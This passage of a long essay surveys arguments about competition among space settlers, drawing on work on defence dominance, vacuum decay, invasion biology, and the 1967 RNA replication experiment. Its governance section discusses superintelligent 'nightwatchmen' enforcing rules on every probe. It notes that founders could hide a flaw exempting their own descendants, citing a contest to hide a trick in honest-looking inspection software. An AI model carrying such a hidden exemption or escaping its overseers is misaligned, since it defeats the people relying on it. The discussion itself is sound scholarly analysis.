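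Torres draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who thinks expansion into space makes catastrophic violence more likely. On this view, even peaceful species would live in permanent fear of war, because none could be sure what its neighbours wanted. This would be true even if nobody wanted a neighbour's resources.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that any discussion of settling space should include the risk of great suffering, but that Torres's picture of universal war is unpersuasive. He worries more that such arguments will delay or prevent settlement, which he regards as humanity's only long-term option. Sandberg argues on physical grounds that an asteroid thrown at nearly the speed of light could devastate a planet but might miss a habitat that had moved 100 metres from its expected position. A first strike could therefore fail to disarm its victim, and the attacker would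 only have made an enemy.

This is a good answer for widely scattered settlers, but it doesn't cover young colonies. Millidge thinks a surprise attack could use few resources to wipe out a civilisation that still depended on planets and Dyson spheres. The equipment for such an attack is hard to distinguish from what a peaceful galaxy uses to move power around, so a neighbour can't prove its good intentions by disarming. Torres's fear would be reasonable under these conditions, and every civilisation passes through that stage. Even afterwards, Millidge's defenders stay safe only by hiding, moving and watching for ever, so they may avoid the wars Torres predicts but still live with much of the fear.

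Earth is most vulnerable now. Wiblin estimates that people could put backups of civilisation on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years, and thinks an alien attack before then is very unlikely. Millidge adds that distant civilisations could have seen life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, but none has destroyed it. This is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to observe it if one had.

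### Attacks that don't depend on distance

Millidge sets aside espionage, computer attacks and propaganda. He expects strong encryption to favour defenders in the long run, and he assumes a united civilisation that corrects errors well enough to leave little room for hostile ideas. Sandberg considers information the more dangerous weapon. In his view, an attacker who knows exactly what you believe can write a letter that wins you over, while one who knows only roughly where you are has to blow up the whole area.

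A message also travels at the speed of light and needs no fuel to slow down. It could change what people care about without damaging their habitats. Defence dominance in the ordinary sense would protect humanness and sentience against conquest, but human values could still be lost through such messages.

Future physics might also allow weapons that no amount of dispersal could protect against. Faster-than-light travel would remove the delays that protect defenders, which is why Millidge excludes it. Within known theory, the most discussed danger is vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space, which Greenblatt counts as an exception to his argument. It would spread too fast for anyone in a habitat to see it coming or escape.

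The commenter who put defence dominance at 80% gives a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay deliberately. The two estimates don't conflict, because the commenter counts defence as dominant if people can easily keep others from taking their resources, and vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. But if the two questions are independent, the chance that defence is dominant and nobody can destroy everything this way is only 48%.

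This danger grows with the number of settlements. Suppose 100 billion systems each have a one in a trillion chance per century of triggering the collapse, whether by malice or accident. The chance that at least one does so within a thousand years is 63%. A lineage with excellent values and strong defences could still die because of someone else's experiment thousands of light years away.

Vacuum decay that began on Earth today would eventually cover almost the entire region that our probes could reach, because the expansion of space limits how far both can travel. Sandberg calls it a local problem because that expansion would keep it from reaching the whole universe. Settlers could survive it only if they were already far enough away when it began.

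People could answer several of these questions without fighting a war. Engineers could calculate how much energy settlers lose by leaving their stars, and how small a cold missile must be for sensors to miss it among natural dust. Better measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark would help physicists judge whether empty space is in its lowest-energy state. It is much harder to predict what distant civilisations would want, and the case for peace depends on most of them wanting something they can get at home.

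### Who benefits from strong defences

Strong defences protect whoever is already there, so if a locust lineage reaches a galaxy first, humane settlers cannot remove it. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that nobody could then fight a just war against a distant regime that was torturing its people.

Defence dominance would therefore weaken selection behind the frontier and make competition at the frontier matter more. Millidge concludes that early civilisations should settle as much as they can, because latecomers will find it hard to take territory from them. Wiblin expects the division of the universe to depend almost entirely on a few million years of settlement. A humane lineage that had reached its territory in time could safely slow down and live well there, but until then the ease of defence would give it another reason to hurry.

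## What spreading populations and laboratory replicators show

Nobody can observe settlers competing to spread through space, but biologists have measured how animals and plants at the front of a population spreading into empty territory come to differ from those behind. In 1967, a team in Illinois bred molecules in a test tube, selecting only for fast copying. The animals and plants are good evidence that an expanding edge favours speed, but much weaker evidence about what settlers would lose through selection for speed.

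### Sorting by distance

The animals at the edge of an expanding range tend to be fast because the slow ones haven't got there yet. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call this spatial sorting and explain how it can change a species. The fast animals have few other neighbours, so they breed with each other. Some reached the edge through strong muscles, others through stamina or by keeping a straight course, and some of their young inherit several of these advantages. The quickest of those young then form the next edge.

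The same three biologists compare this to a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. The race stops periodically, and nearby boats swap rowers. Because the leading boats have a higher proportion of good rowers, some of the new crews at the front will be better than any of the original crews.

Speed can evolve in this way even if it doesn't help an animal to survive or have more young. Suppose half of a population moves one kilometre in each generation and the other half moves two, all in the same direction, and every animal leaves one descendant. After ten generations, half the population is still slow, but the slow animals are 10 kilometres from the start and the fast ones are 20, so only fast animals are at the front. In a computer model by Shine and colleagues, genes for dispersal had no effect on how many offspring an animal had. They did not spread in a population that stayed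 in place for 500 generations, but after 100 generations of expansion they had become common at the front.

Hanson's frontier could therefore fill with fast settlers under weaker assumptions than he made. Sorting alone would put them there, and ordinary selection would also favour them because leaders in space claim the empty systems. However, probes don't mate, so a good engine in one lineage and a good shield in another wouldn't be combined unless the colonies shared designs. Neighbouring colonies could do that by radio, and unlike animals they could choose which features to combine.

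### The cane toads of Australia

The best-studied case is the cane toad, which people released in northeastern Queensland in 1935. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads spread by 1 to 15 kilometres a year in the following decades and later by 55 to 60 kilometres a year. Toads at the front move more than 200 metres on an average night, while those in long-settled areas move less than 10. When researchers bred toads in the laboratory and raised the young under identical conditions, the young inherited their parents' rate of dispersal, so differences in terrain can't be the whole explanation.

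The toads improved in only some aspects of movement. Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, in *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, found that front toads have more endurance than toads from long-settled areas but are no faster in a sprint. *It is lonely at the front* reports that, unexpectedly, the toads' legs became shorter relative to body length as they crossed Australia, then longer again in the populations at the very front. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, which combines many radio-tracking studies, found that toads moved farther the closer they were to the tropical front, but found no such increase in eastern Australia.

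Shine and colleagues report that the traits that help toads at the front travel also cause spinal injuries, and that the most mobile toads die at higher rates. They take this as a sign that sorting is at work, because natural selection alone would not favour animals that do worse. But they admit that nobody has measured how many surviving young the fast toads leave over a lifetime. Toads at the front also find more food and fewer competitors, which could make up for the injuries.

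Researchers disagreed about whether fast dispersal explained the injuries. Bower, Yasumiba and colleagues (2018), in *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape*, examined a wider sample of 2,415 toads and linked the arthritis to hot climates instead. The two groups then reanalysed the data together. Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal*, concluded that both groups were right, because the arthritis is more common in populations founded by fast-dispersing toads and also more common in the tropics.

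In similar fieldwork, Renault, Rantier and colleagues (*Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion*, 2025) compared beetles at an invasion front on the sub-Antarctic Kerguelen islands with beetles from established populations, and concluded that both size and behaviour matter for dispersal. But a natural invasion happens only once, over ground that changes along the way, so field researchers can't easily separate the effects of evolution from those of chance and climate.

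### Experiments that switch evolution off

Laboratory researchers can repeat the same expansion many times and prevent sorting in some runs. Williams, Kendall and Levine did this with thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small plant that nearly always pollinates itself (*Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, 2016). They sowed 14 genetic types in equal numbers at one end of a row of pots and let the seeds disperse. In the comparison rows, they replaced each generation's seedlings with plants drawn at random from the original seed, so the population could spread but not evolve.

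In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread through a line of dishes connected by tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish. They left nine invasions alone. In nine others, they gathered all the beetles after each round of travel and put them back at random, with the same number in each dish as before, so a beetle that had travelled far was no more likely than any other to breed at the front. In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017) used a similar method with flour beetles in 60 small landscapes.

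| Organism and setting | Generations | Effect of evolution on spread | Growth or competitive ability at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thale cress, unbroken rows | 6 | 11% farther | Competitive ability rose |
| Thale cress, widest gaps between pots | 6 | 200% farther | Competitive ability rose |
| Bean beetles | 10 | 8.9% farther | No change in reproductive rate |
| Flour beetles | 8 | 6% faster | Growth rate 9.9% lower |

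Most of these gains are small compared with the toads'. The 11% figure might be due to chance, since a difference that large would turn up about 6% of the time if evolution had no effect. For the flour beetles, the plausible range is about 1% to 12%. The large effect appeared only where the gaps between pots were 12 times the average distance a seed travels.

Stars are also separated by wide gaps, so the patchy rows may be the closest match to settlement in space. Plants had to become crowded on one side of a gap before a rare seed got across, which favoured types that could still produce many seeds when crowded. Hanson's colonies also build up before they launch. A lineage that was good at crossing gaps might therefore also be strong at home, making it harder for slower settlers to overtake it. This fits poorly with *Living on the Edge*, a review of research on invasion fronts, which describes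 front populations as increasingly suited to colonising new ground rather than to competing with their own kind.

### What faster spread costs

The flour beetle populations at the front grew more slowly, but faster dispersal was probably not the cause. If travelling used up energy that the beetles needed for breeding, the populations that dispersed best should have bred worst. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found almost no relation between the two (a correlation of 0.08). They think gene surfing is a more likely cause. Only a few individuals start each new population at the front, so a harmful gene can become common there by luck, and their descendants carry it forward.

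Founding groups in space could be even smaller. In Hanson's model, an average of one probe from each colony survives to start another, so every frontier colony may descend from a single machine. A lineage could lose its founders' love of music through one early accident, even if music had never slowed anyone down. A slightly wasteful habit could also spread across a whole region because the first probe to arrive happened to have it.

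How much luck matters seems to depend on how a species breeds. Among the bean beetles, the variance in speed between repeated invasions was 41 times as large when evolution could act, and the two slowest invasions were evolving ones. In the plants, however, evolution made spread more predictable. Ochocki and Miller suggest that self-pollinating plants behave like a set of fixed lineages, so the fastest takes over, while beetles keep mixing their genes into new combinations. Self-copying probes would be more like the plants. But Williams and colleagues saw signs in the unbroken rows of plants that types that got ahead by chance tended to stay ahead.

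Organisms that spread faster do not always consume more. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015) found that dispersal increased as populations spread through small laboratory landscapes. But populations were denser at the edge than at the centre, the reverse of what existing theory predicted. They suggest that the better travellers were worse at foraging, so they fed more prudently and left more food for their neighbours. Hanson expects settlers at the frontier to quickly use up whatever resources they can. In this experiment, selection for spreading led to restraint instead, but that does not refute him, because engineers might build probes that both travel and mine well.

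Spreading can also depend on shared effort. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* secretes a soap-like substance that lets a whole colony slide across a plate. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* describes a strain engineered so that a sugar controls how much it secretes. Up to a sugar concentration of 0.25%, colonies that secreted more of the substance spread farther. Above that, the energy they used to make it held them back. At the best dose, they also outgrew colonies that made none. Within a mixed colony, however, selection favours bacteria that make none and slide along on what their neighbours produce. So competition between groups can preserve a trait that competition within them would remove, much as Hanson suggested for colonies that cooperate along the same path. But this trait survives because it helps the group spread, and good treatment of the weak might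 not help a group spread.

### After the front has passed

Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, studied one site near Darwin as the invasion moved through. Starting three years after the first toads arrived, they dissected more than 1,200 over three years. Later females had shorter legs, and both sexes soon had wider heads, which makes them less suited to long journeys. Males developed rougher skin and other signs of sexual maturity. Their testes grew heavier relative to body size in the second year but shrank again in the third.

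This looks like what happens when speed stops being such an advantage and other traits matter more, but the evidence for a trade-off between long legs and reproduction is weak. Toads with longer legs tended to have smaller reproductive organs, but leg length accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The females' ovaries did not change significantly from year to year. Kelehear and Shine also couldn't tell whether the later toads had different genes or had developed differently in more crowded conditions.

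The first toads to arrive in an area did not settle there either. Researchers who marked toads and tried to recapture them found none that stayed for more than a year, so later arrivals must have replaced the earlier ones. This resembles the second wave that Hanson left out of his model. But later toads can move in because the first ones leave. If the first settlers of a star system stay there, and can defend it as easily as Millidge thinks, a gentler second wave will be unable to settle there.

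Sorting may also leave the interior with a population more inclined to stay, even if no newcomers arrive. Shine and colleagues imagine an island where every large-winged insect flies to better habitat on the mainland. The small-winged ones stay and interbreed, and after many generations the island's insects may be unable to fly, even if flying was never dangerous. Similarly, if restless people keep leaving an old star system, those who remain will increasingly be people who like it there. How humane they are would still depend on what people who like to stay happen to value.

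### RNA with nothing to do but copy itself

Writers who fear the loss of human nature often cite a more extreme experiment. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put RNA, the genetic material of a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with an enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the copying time to five minutes, so only molecules that finished quickly were likely to reach the next tube. The whole series took less than 14 hours of copying.

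After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce working viruses. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length and replicated 15 times as fast as the original. Much of the increase came from having less to copy, but Mills and colleagues concluded that the RNA had also come to work better with the enzyme.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala treats the result as a warning. He argues that technology will remove the constraints that keep human traits useful, and that people will be tempted to shed those traits until competition leaves something no longer even remotely human. He says that 74 generations reduced the RNA from 4,500 bases, the units of its code, to 220. The 1967 experiment had 74 transfers, each with several rounds of copying, and left 17% of the RNA, which would be about 765 of 4,500 bases. These differences don't affect his argument, since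 765 bases were still far too few to make a virus.

A greater weakness is how much the researchers gave the RNA. In nature, the virus has to get into a bacterium, make part of its copying enzyme there, and build a protein coat to protect its genes on the way to the next host. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the finished enzyme, provided fresh building blocks every few minutes, and moved the RNA to each new tube, so it didn't have to find a host. The enzyme came from bacteria infected with complete viruses, so the shortened RNA still depended on viruses that had the parts it had lost.

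A probe at the frontier would have none of this help. At every stop it must find ore, build a factory and produce working copies that can cross space to the next, and a probe that lost any of these abilities would leave no descendants. The RNA is more like Bostrom's uploads, who can rent whatever faculties they lack. The experiment therefore supports his worry about minds in a crowded market better than a worry about interstellar settlers.

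Even under these conditions, the RNA had to keep whatever parts the enzyme needed to recognise and copy it, and random fragments of the original couldn't complete a copy. A similar process would discard sentience if it is like the genes for the coat, but if it is like the parts that the enzyme recognises, the fastest replicators would all have it. The experiment can't show which is the case, because no one expects a strand of RNA to be sentient.

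### Where the comparison with settlers fails

The usual reason for thinking that machines wouldn't evolve this way is that they would make few copying errors, and Shulman expects error correction to make them extremely rare. That would have kept the RNA from becoming shorter, which required errors, but it wouldn't have stopped the plants from evolving. Williams and colleagues started with 14 types that bred almost as true as clones, and the population evolved through changes in how common each type was. Suppose 14 founders each launch a different probe design, and one design leaves 5% more daughters per generation than the others. After 53 generations, it will make up half of the newest probes, even if no probe ever contains a copying error. But with perfect copying, the population can never become faster than its fastest founder.

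Settlers' ability to plan could either restrain this kind of evolution or speed it up. Unlike toads, which can't foresee that their descendants will have bad backs, settlers could foresee such harm and forbid the design that caused it. They could also imitate the experimenters who stopped the plants from evolving, by requiring every colony to build its probes from the founders' original plans instead of its own improved ones. Someone would have to enforce that rule, though, just as someone in the laboratory had to replace the seedlings each generation. Settlers who wanted to win could also design a better engine on purpose, which would take them far less time than waiting for a lucky mutation.

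Longer flights mean that selection takes more years, but not more generations. The toads sped up several-fold in about 75 years, or roughly 75 generations, since they mature in about a year. In the earlier worked example, where each hop takes 360 years, 75 generations would take 27,000 years and carry the frontier less than a quarter of the way across the Milky Way, leaving plenty of time for sorting. But if the race lasts only two or three generations, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the experiments give much less reason to worry. Among the flour beetles, evolving and shuffled populations had spread about equally far after two generations.

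A frontier that already moves at 0.832c could not accelerate as the toads' did, because even rivals travelling at the speed of light would advance only 20% faster. The toads could speed up greatly because their ancestors hardly travelled at all, whereas engineers may reach the best practical speed before the first launch. The early stages of settlement, when probes are still slow, would be more like the toads' invasion.

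### Why a faster toad says little about sentience

These studies strongly suggest that selection would soon act on varied, independent settlers at a frontier. In each of the controlled experiments with plants and beetles, populations that could evolve spread farther on average within ten generations, without anyone having to intend it. But the other changes followed no common pattern. Breeding slowed in one beetle species and stayed the same in another, and the plants became better competitors. What happened to a trait depended on what it did for the organism in that setting, so to predict what would happen to sentience, we would first need to know what sentience does and whether a mind can do the same things without it.

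None of the researchers measured subjective experience. Toads at the front of the spread travel farther and have more spinal arthritis than other toads, but nothing in the studies suggests that they feel less. If toads can feel pain, those at the front may be just as sentient as the others and worse off, which is closer to Carlsmith's fear of a miserable competitive world than to Bostrom's fear of a world without sentience.

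## Accepting the outcome of competition or limiting it

Hanson worked out how a race through interstellar space would select for speed, but he does not want anyone to stop evolution from changing his descendants. He expects them to keep competing for a very long time and to acquire new values as the world changes, and he accepts this. Bostrom and Carlsmith think some outcomes would be bad enough to justify limits on competition, although both worry about what those limits could lead to.

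### Why Hanson accepts changed values

One of Hanson's examples is music. If his descendants came to communicate by text, they might lose interest in sound, and music would become a niche taste while other forms of art continued. He doesn't think this would be terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify a desperate gamble to prevent it.

Every generation has differed from the one before it. Hanson observes that many conservatives are proud of ancestors who changed in order to win past contests, yet oppose further change. If a band of foragers had been able to fix human values permanently twelve thousand years ago, it might have forbidden farming, cities and obedience to strangers, and nobody today would hold the values that people now want to protect. Anyone who wants to fix values must also decide how much to fix. Few people would want to fix tastes in clothes, while fixing only an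 aim as general as wanting to reproduce would permit almost any other change. Hanson asks why everyone else should accept one person's choice between these extremes.

Fixed values can also become a handicap. Hanson thinks evolution has let creatures get what they want by changing their wants along with their surroundings. For example, settlers who longed for open skies would be miserable in a sealed habitat, but their children might thrive there if they had stopped caring about the sky. He expects the need for such change to end fairly soon by evolutionary standards, because competition will produce descendants who value reproduction directly, an aim that suits any world. This forecast makes his position harder to accept, because if those descendants cared about nothing else, they would closely resemble Carlsmith's locusts.

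Hanson also fears the control needed to keep values fixed. So far, he argues, competition between the largest units has been the only robust cure for systems that decay or destroy themselves. Rivals can replace a failing firm, but a government of everyone would have no rivals. Its rulers might also forbid the settlement of places too distant for them to control. Hanson would risk a single superintelligent ruler only if he were quite sure that every other course led to almost no value, and he isn't. He would rather people try new institutions on a small scale and copy the ones that work.

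As evidence that competition need not destroy value, he points to half a billion years of animals with brains and about a hundred billion human lives, which he thinks have been worth living on average. People who see mostly suffering in wild nature would dispute that. The evidence is also incomplete, because as far as anyone knows, no animal has ever had to compete with a rival that could do everything it did without feeling anything.

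### Successors who feel nothing

Hanson's tolerance is easy to share when the successors enjoy their lives. People in a future colony might find music dull and devote themselves to an art that nobody alive now could follow. We and they might think each other's taste poor, but their lives would still be good for them. By contrast, Bostrom's economy of unconscious components would contain nobody whose life could be good.

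The comparison with earlier generations holds only if the successors have experiences. A forager might have been appalled by farming villages, but the villagers had their own view of their lives, which we consider when we judge the change. If the successors have no experiences, we have nothing to weigh against the ancestors' objection. Winning the competition does not make up for this. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that killed every mammal, which would show that the germ was fitter but not that its victory was good.

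Hanson replies that he sees no good reason to expect competition to be more likely than an all-powerful AI to eliminate creatures who value their experiences. This is a fair point about the alternatives, since a ruler that mistook unconscious machines for conscious ones could fill the galaxy with them. But it doesn't oblige anyone to accept every change. A person could welcome new tastes, customs and bodies and still insist that our successors be sentient and glad to be alive.

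### Changing what evolution rewards

Bostrom considers two ways society could protect agents that feel and play. It could prevent their rivals from arising or change the conditions that favour those rivals.

Bostrom thinks prevention would fail. Even with perfect copying, uploads that learn, swap modules or add new faculties might change in ways nobody predicted. To rule this out, a society would have to ban experiment and enhancement, and he considers such a static world undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also give up leisure to multiply, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical. More modestly, he suggests that an upload trying an enhancement could give an unchanged copy of itself the authority to reverse the change if it turned out badly.

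Bostrom's preferred policy is to tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that keep their capacity for experience and play. In the earlier example, where conscious agents multiply 0.1% less in each generation, a tax that slowed their rivals by the same amount would let both groups grow at the same rate, and everyone could still use unconscious labour for the tasks where it helps most. He does not object to unconscious agents that add to total wealth without taking over the places where conscious ones live. However, the tax office would need to know which designs are conscious, and it might not be able to tell from how well a mind performs.

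He doubts that a free market would preserve conscious beings without such a policy. Suppose a million people want conscious beings to exist in the distant future. Each knows that a single contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the conscious beings disappear.

A single country could not solve the problem either. If it taxed its most competitive agents and its neighbour didn't, the neighbour would grow faster, and selection would act on countries instead of individuals. The first country might even drop the policy as soon as it saw that it was going to lose. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere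 shared and that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, so long as it kept the power to step in later.

### When nobody chooses the future

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could in principle keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that win but that nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate well enough to do the same by agreement. Finally, defence could have such an advantage over attack that each group could ignore its competitors. If a future without any of these is bound to be an evolutionary one, then

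P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

This is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to use its power. The bound also assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI systems first. Assadi gives no figures for the three terms. If each were 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5%. For three equal terms to bring the bound below 1%, each condition would need more than a 78% chance of holding, given that the ones before it had failed. Assadi concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

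The evidence on each condition is mixed. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have grown from bands to superpowers, which might suggest that a world government will come next. People can also share a resource without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day. The fishers could police the system themselves because each of them could see who was in the wrong place. But settlers in different star systems would learn of a breach only years after it happened.

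Defence has also preserved a way of life that could not compete. Foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their customs while farmers took over the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. This is a reason to doubt that only a singleton could resist selection. If settlers can defend a star system using few resources, they can keep a tax that favours conscious minds whatever their neighbours do, though they would still lose out to those neighbours in settling new systems.

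Assadi warns against taking comfort from the present, when many countries keep wasteful policies for decades and suffer little for it. Technology now changes so quickly that the best institutions for one period have little time to spread before the next begins. If progress slows, selection will have more time to act.

### Escaping the law

Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider what happens when police pursue criminals in deep space, or when a powerful group tries to restrain a weaker one. They assume that settlers can turn any new resources into more factories, which makes both escape and expansion fairly easy for any group of reasonable size. A group trying to escape would leave at a significant fraction of the speed of light, but a group that wanted to prevent this could expand first and claim the systems the escapees would need.

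This could work, judging by the numbers in the earlier worked example. Suppose the authorities' settlements spread at 0.832c and have a century's head start over a fugitive group whose probes fly at 0.9c. A probe that never stopped would overtake the authorities after about 1,100 light years. If 1% of the remaining probes fail in each light year, only about one in 60,000 would get that far. Any probe that stopped sooner to build more would have to do so in a system the authorities already held.

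But this remedy would require the authorities to join the race they wanted to restrain, since they can keep outlaws from claiming the stars only by getting there first. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that which groups expand first, and under what conditions, could determine what kind of society people have in space.

### Rules that travel with the settlers

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could govern distant settlers by giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of these laws would require colonists to pass the same desire on to their offspring and probes. The singleton could also postpone wide settlement until engineers knew how to make such a desire last.

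*AI 2040*, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, briefly suggests something similar in its supplement on space governance. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under the supplement's suggestion, every probe to another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to keep the colony from seizing other people's resources. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

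*A nightwatchman on every probe*, an August 2026 essay from the research group Forethought, develops this idea. It argues that punishment after the fact cannot work across such distances. Neighbours might not hear of a galaxy's conquest for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than fight a distant war. Enforcement therefore has to happen locally and before the crime.

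Each nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligent machines. It would block any probe launch that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman or that broke rules against wasteful racing. Otherwise it would enforce a short code against taking others' property, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, and the inhabitants would govern themselves.

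Such a code could greatly weaken selection for speed. If the founders divided up the unsettled systems before launch, or limited the resources a colony could burn to reach them, a slower lineage would keep its share however late it arrived. But the code would not prevent the losses that Bostrom describes within an economy. A colony could respect every border while its conscious minds gradually lost their resources to unconscious ones. The code would keep this loss from spreading beyond the colony's borders, but would need something like Bostrom's tax to prevent it within them.

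The ban on suffering would be the hardest part to write, because it would need a definition of suffering that covers minds of every possible design. A ban on conquest or on certain launches requires no theory of consciousness. Superintelligent advisers might help with the definition, but people would then rely on machines whose judgement about experience they could not check.

Rivals might also struggle to trust a machine they had built together. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers hid a trick in honest-looking software for a fictional nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Founders who hid a similar flaw in the nightwatchmen could exempt their own descendants.

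An accidental flaw could be just as serious. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal bug. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that the protection fails everywhere. If the colonies are split evenly among ten independent designs, the chance that at least one design is faulty rises to nearly 10%, but each faulty design affects only a tenth of the colonies. Using several designs is therefore safer against tyranny, since most colonies would remain free, but more dangerous if a single rogue system could trigger vacuum decay and destroy everything within reach. Forethought recognises this trade-off but offers no solution.

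### How long the rules would have to last

Competition could restart whenever the controls failed. Assadi points out that a world government that lasted a million years would still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life. A system of control with a one in a million chance of collapsing each century would have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, but almost no chance of lasting 10 billion.

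The risk must therefore keep falling. Bostrom proposes that colonists check their offspring more strictly as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. If the risk were 1% in the first thousand years and halved every thousand years after that, the total risk would never exceed 2%. This works only as long as the checks keep improving, and engineers may eventually reach the limits of what is possible.

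Alternatively, the controls could end once they were no longer needed. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after settlers had claimed every reachable system and the expansion of space had cut galaxies off from one another. A disaster in one region could then no longer spread to the rest. Most lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction of all lives would be under surveillance. But expansion does not separate galaxies within the same group, so the Milky Way would remain exposed to disasters in Andromeda. The separation would also take tens of billions of years. Forethought accepts that, once the nightwatchmen were off, nothing would prevent great suffering inside an isolated region.

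### The dangers of control

Carlsmith compares limiting competition to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government that suppressed every rival before it could grow strong would be doing much the same. He fears totalitarian rule, but also a more mundane failure, where the authorities behave like a guild or a monopoly, keep newcomers out and become incompetent. Learning and exploration might stop, and harmless ways of life might disappear because they differed from an approved culture. He warns that people who call for more control tend to picture the version they would like best, and may not get it.

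A government without rivals could also survive its own failures. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects would have no free country to compare it with. Stagnation might help it last, because a regime that avoids all change is unlikely to allow the changes that would remove it.

Settlers who are left alone may still not be free. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* argues that the distances of space encourage isolation, which helps tyrants. *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* adds that people who depend on one another to survive in a lethal environment will need strict safety rules, and that this dependence gives whoever is in charge a great deal of control. Even the laws that protect freedom may have to be so extensive that they become despotic. A nightwatchman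 that upheld a right to leave would help the subjects of a local tyrant, but one that guarded only property and borders would protect the tyrant from outside interference.

Whoever writes the code could also make present injustices permanent. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to how the proposal's epilogue and space supplement treat the distribution of wealth that exists before advanced AI. Dividing space among today's states would raise a similar problem, since a dictatorship that received a share might keep it for ever. Forethought's essay *How to make the future better* warns that even a democratic country could become autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour, and recommends preventing any single country from dominating. A singleton formed by one victorious state is therefore a particularly dangerous way to protect human values.

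Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless engineers could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It thinks such guarantees will probably be possible one day, but it does not trust any current government with this kind of surveillance. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need considerable restraint on competition, at least on locusts, despite the risks. When a listener remarked that this sounded like liberal democracy's targeted limits on capitalism, he agreed that he hadn't moved far from that.

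### Narrow limits and broad ones

Another listener proposed that everyone agree to allow any values except those of locusts. Carlsmith said such a narrow ban would help if locusts were the only problem, but people would first have to go through the other ways bad values might win, such as a willingness to lie or to act without thinking.

A ban on locust values would also be hard to enforce. Under Shulman's plan, humane settlers behave almost exactly like ruthless ones until the race is nearly over, so inspectors could tell them apart only by reading their minds. As a third listener pointed out, "half-locusts" would probably come before complete ones, and many ordinary people and companies already value growth partly for its own sake. Inspectors would have to decide how much of that is too much, and might end up punishing ambition.

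A limit on conduct avoids both difficulties. The founders could forbid any colony to burn more than a fixed share of its system on launches, and a nightwatchman could check this by measuring energy and mass. Even Carlsmith's paper clip machine would accept such a rule if everyone else had to obey it. A locust would want to break it, so the rule would have to be backed by force, but nobody would have to judge the locust's motives. This seems a better first limit than a ban on values, though it would not protect a conscious minority within a colony.

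Broader limits would restrict settlement itself, or reproduction, technical progress and military power. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) discusses Deudney's opposition to settling other planets and mining asteroids. Such a ban is simple to check while everyone lives around one star, because large launches are hard to hide. But it would give up almost all the good lives that space could support. The broadest ban would also do the most damage if it failed even once, because a group that got away would find every other star system empty, with no one to stop it.

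Limits that people place on themselves would not bind other civilisations. Asked about this, Carlsmith accepted that a restrained civilisation would probably lose to aliens who had spent their whole history maximising their power, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach. Assadi, following Lukas Finnveden, notes that civilisations from different planets would face the coordination problem again each time they met.

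People could test some of these rules before relying on them. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests giving everyone ten times the resources they have now, rather than a share of the universe at once, then waiting to see what goes wrong before the next tenfold increase. About seven more steps would bring them to their share of the Sun's full output, while everybody was still close enough to correct mistakes. Hanson prefers small trials like this, and it would probably expose badly written rules and dishonest inspectors, but it could not show whether a nightwatchman would stay loyal for a million years.
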